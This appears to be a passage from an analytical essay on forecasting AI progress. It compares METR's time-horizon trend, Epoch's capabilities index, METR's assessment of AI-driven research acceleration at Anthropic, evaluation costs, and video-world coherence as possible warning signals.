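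The doubts in August came from the same problem. Lifland and colleagues didn't know which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They also disagreed about how much the trend would speed up as models improved. So they added two other methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave fairly similar dates, which is mildly reassuring.

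The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that to 75%. Most measures were behind the scenario, but the most important one, how much AI was speeding up AI research, moved ahead of it. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues judged that this speedup had reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later.

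### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. Growing from 27 hours to a working month takes log₂(6.2) = 2.6 doublings, which is 9.5 months at METR's latest rate and 18 months at the old one.

Asking for 80% success instead of 50% delays the date a good deal. The 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon if the success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, and 3.4 doublings behind if the slope is 0.41. Counting from November 2026:

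| Requirement for a 167-hour task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| 80% success, slope 0.6 | 4.9 | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) |
| 80% success, slope 0.41 | 6.0 | 22 months (September 2028) | 42 months (May 2030) |

The dates in the table span nearly three years, and they don't account for the trend speeding up or slowing down. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, each date is one doubling later, which is 3.6 or 7 months depending on the doubling time used.

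A month may not be a natural threshold. Cotra notes that debugging one test is hard to split among several people, while a month-long software project often consists of shorter tasks that different people could do at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them that kept good records might make steady progress on far larger projects. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without any one agent staying coherent for much longer. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

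### What happened at Anthropic

The best recent outcome to compare with these forecasts is how much AI has sped up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this inside one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

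They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. After October 2025, scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this figure might be lower because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

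*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

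In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress, plausibly because of AI, is twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

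Cotra also argued that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress means finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, research work must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra rounded this up to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

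This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments are equally important. If researchers' work counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, the same calculation would give about 3 to 5 times before any rounding up. With the shares reversed, it would give 8 to 27 times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people are not very good at judging their own speed-up.

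Some readers of the assessment doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents weren't good enough then to be the reason. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits it quite well. METR may have good answers to both points in the redacted evidence, but outsiders can't tell.

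### Did the horizon give warning?

Growth in coherent length gave forecasters some useful signal. In March, Cotra wrote that there was no longer a solid trend that could rule out AI research being fully automated soon, and gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their forecasts in April, largely because of the time horizon. Both updates came at least seven months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

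But the size of the speed-up surprised people who followed the horizon closely. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

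The size of this miss depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it contributed a factor of about 1.7. If it caused 80% of the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all companies, it contributed a factor of about 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

The horizon's growth rate showed no sign of speeding up. If horizons had followed Anthropic's index, doubling the pace of progress would have cut the doubling time from January's 89 days to about 45, but METR's November estimate was about 110. This may be because the horizon trend follows the best public models from any company, while the speed-up was at Anthropic and partly in unreleased models. Nostalgebraist's account, in which the industry's leading edge sped up only once, in 2024, would also explain it. METR also changed the tasks between the two estimates, which alone makes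 comparing them unreliable.

Better evidence of the size of the speed-up came from inside Anthropic, but outsiders either couldn't see it or had good reason to distrust it. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's staff surveys put the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later, in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a real fourfold speed-up across all staff work very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and its framing, and asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier notice.

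Anthropic also reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's trials with developers had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought those figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

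In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR later calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A direct measure of research speed was therefore available about three months before the public heard the figure of two, which supports disclosure more than it supports any particular benchmark.

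Self-replication gives a second, rougher comparison. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's horizon estimate more than doubled, and the success rate in the replication tests by Air and colleagues rose fivefold. The horizon estimate would therefore have helped someone who hadn't run the replication tests, but it didn't rise before the success rate did.

### Would a general index have done as well?

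Growth in coherent length has probably been a useful forecasting signal, at least for spotting changes in the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates were identified in hindsight, so they don't show that anyone could have noticed the change in the index six months before the change in the horizon. But they don't suggest that the horizon changed first, either. METR itself used an index, not the horizon, for its main public estimate of Anthropic's progress.

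An index is also cheaper and easier to maintain. Epoch AI can add a new benchmark when an old one becomes too easy, and can use scores others have already published. In May 2026, METR still had no time-horizon estimate for several notable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's index is less general than its name suggests. In its April study, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of setting. The WeirdML record before reasoning models covers only about a year, so the study could have missed an acceleration. Still, the index and the horizon may have sped up together because both largely measure skills that companies train for.

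The horizon does have one clear advantage, which is that people can understand its units. A government could require extra safeguards for a model that can do a month of skilled work, but it would be hard to tell from an index score of 160 what to worry about. For this reason, people explaining the index often convert it into hours, as Naam did.

Neither measure shows how much a given gain will matter. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in the amount of research work AI can do. If danger can grow that steeply, a smooth trend in either measure may give very little warning. To show that horizons add information beyond the index, researchers would need to compare models with the same index score but different horizons and check whether the longer-horizon models were more dangerous. There doesn't seem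 to be a published test of this kind.

### Messy work, unequal steps and expensive tests

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Ho asks why AI hadn't automated most ten-minute office tasks if it could do hour-long software tasks. Part of the answer is that models lack context. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it may not know what two colleagues agreed over lunch or how keen the sender is on a job offer. Ho also describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which finds that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, though the conversion from playing strength to time is speculative. Long horizons in chess plainly didn't predict how well AI would do other work, and horizons in software could turn out to be a poor guide too.

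METR's usual reply is that the growth rate matters more than the level. In the discussion under Ho's essay, a METR researcher predicted that tasks closer to real economic work would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at a similar rate. If so, capabilities would arrive later than forecast by a fixed delay. Naam estimates that METR-style 80% horizons are about 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measures for the same models on its own internal work. If that gap stayed constant, the delay would be five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate.

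The reply fails if models improve more slowly at messy work, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress. But this is still the most serious objection, because shifting the forecast by a year or two can't correct for a gap that keeps widening.

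Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. This is less of a problem for forecasting, because predicting when models will reach 167 hours (a month of work) only requires the trend to continue. But METR's old suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so how difficulty rises from there to 167 hours is a guess.

Money and time are more practical problems. If METR had three people attempt each of 30 tasks lasting 167 hours, it would need about 15,000 hours of skilled work. That would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million at the rates METR has paid, before counting the many attempts that people would abandon. Each attempt would take a month, and the horizon grows by about 21% a month at the current rate. A full evaluation also requires about 1,000 model runs and has usually taken METR at least one or two weeks.

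Evaluators can save most of the human time by estimating task lengths rather than timing people. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four shifts a forecast by two doublings, or about seven months. That error is tolerable for telling 2027 from 2030, but not for deciding whether this month's model needs extra safeguards. AISI's cyber tasks, which are closer to a specific danger, also became too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so the horizon has been hardest to measure in the models that people most wanted to know about.

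The horizon is also fairly easy to game, since companies can train on the kinds of tasks it uses. This gaming is partly progress, because training on long tasks teaches models real skills, but it makes the horizon a worse guide to how well they do tasks that software can't grade.

### Does video add any information?

For someone who already knows the software horizon and Epoch's index, video would be useful only if unexpected jumps in video coherence tended to come before unexpected jumps in what agents can do.

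The data can't show that growth in coherent length has been a useful forecasting signal. Depending on which reported figures one compares, the time for which Google DeepMind's Genie worlds stay coherent has doubled every three months, doubled every 15 months, or not grown at all. A forecaster who applied these doubling times to software horizons in August 2025, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, would have predicted less than five hours by late October 2026 at the slower rate and about 73 hours at the faster one. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which lies between the two predictions, but the range is too wide to add anything to a forecast.

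Coherence is cheaper to measure in video, because checking whether a wall has changed color doesn't require paying a programmer for a month of work. But the measure is easy to game, since a nearly static video can score well. It is also only weakly linked to danger. Keeping a room consistent while a camera turns requires memory and stable images, whereas breaking into a network requires choosing actions, reading the results and changing the plan.

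At present, growth in video coherence deserves almost no weight in forecasts of dangerous autonomous agents. It would deserve more if a jump in coherence came from a method that could plausibly work for agents too, such as a new way of training models to recover from their own errors. Even then, the sensible next step would be to test the method on an agent. Robots may be an exception, because developers could train them in generated worlds, and worlds that stay coherent for longer would allow longer practice.
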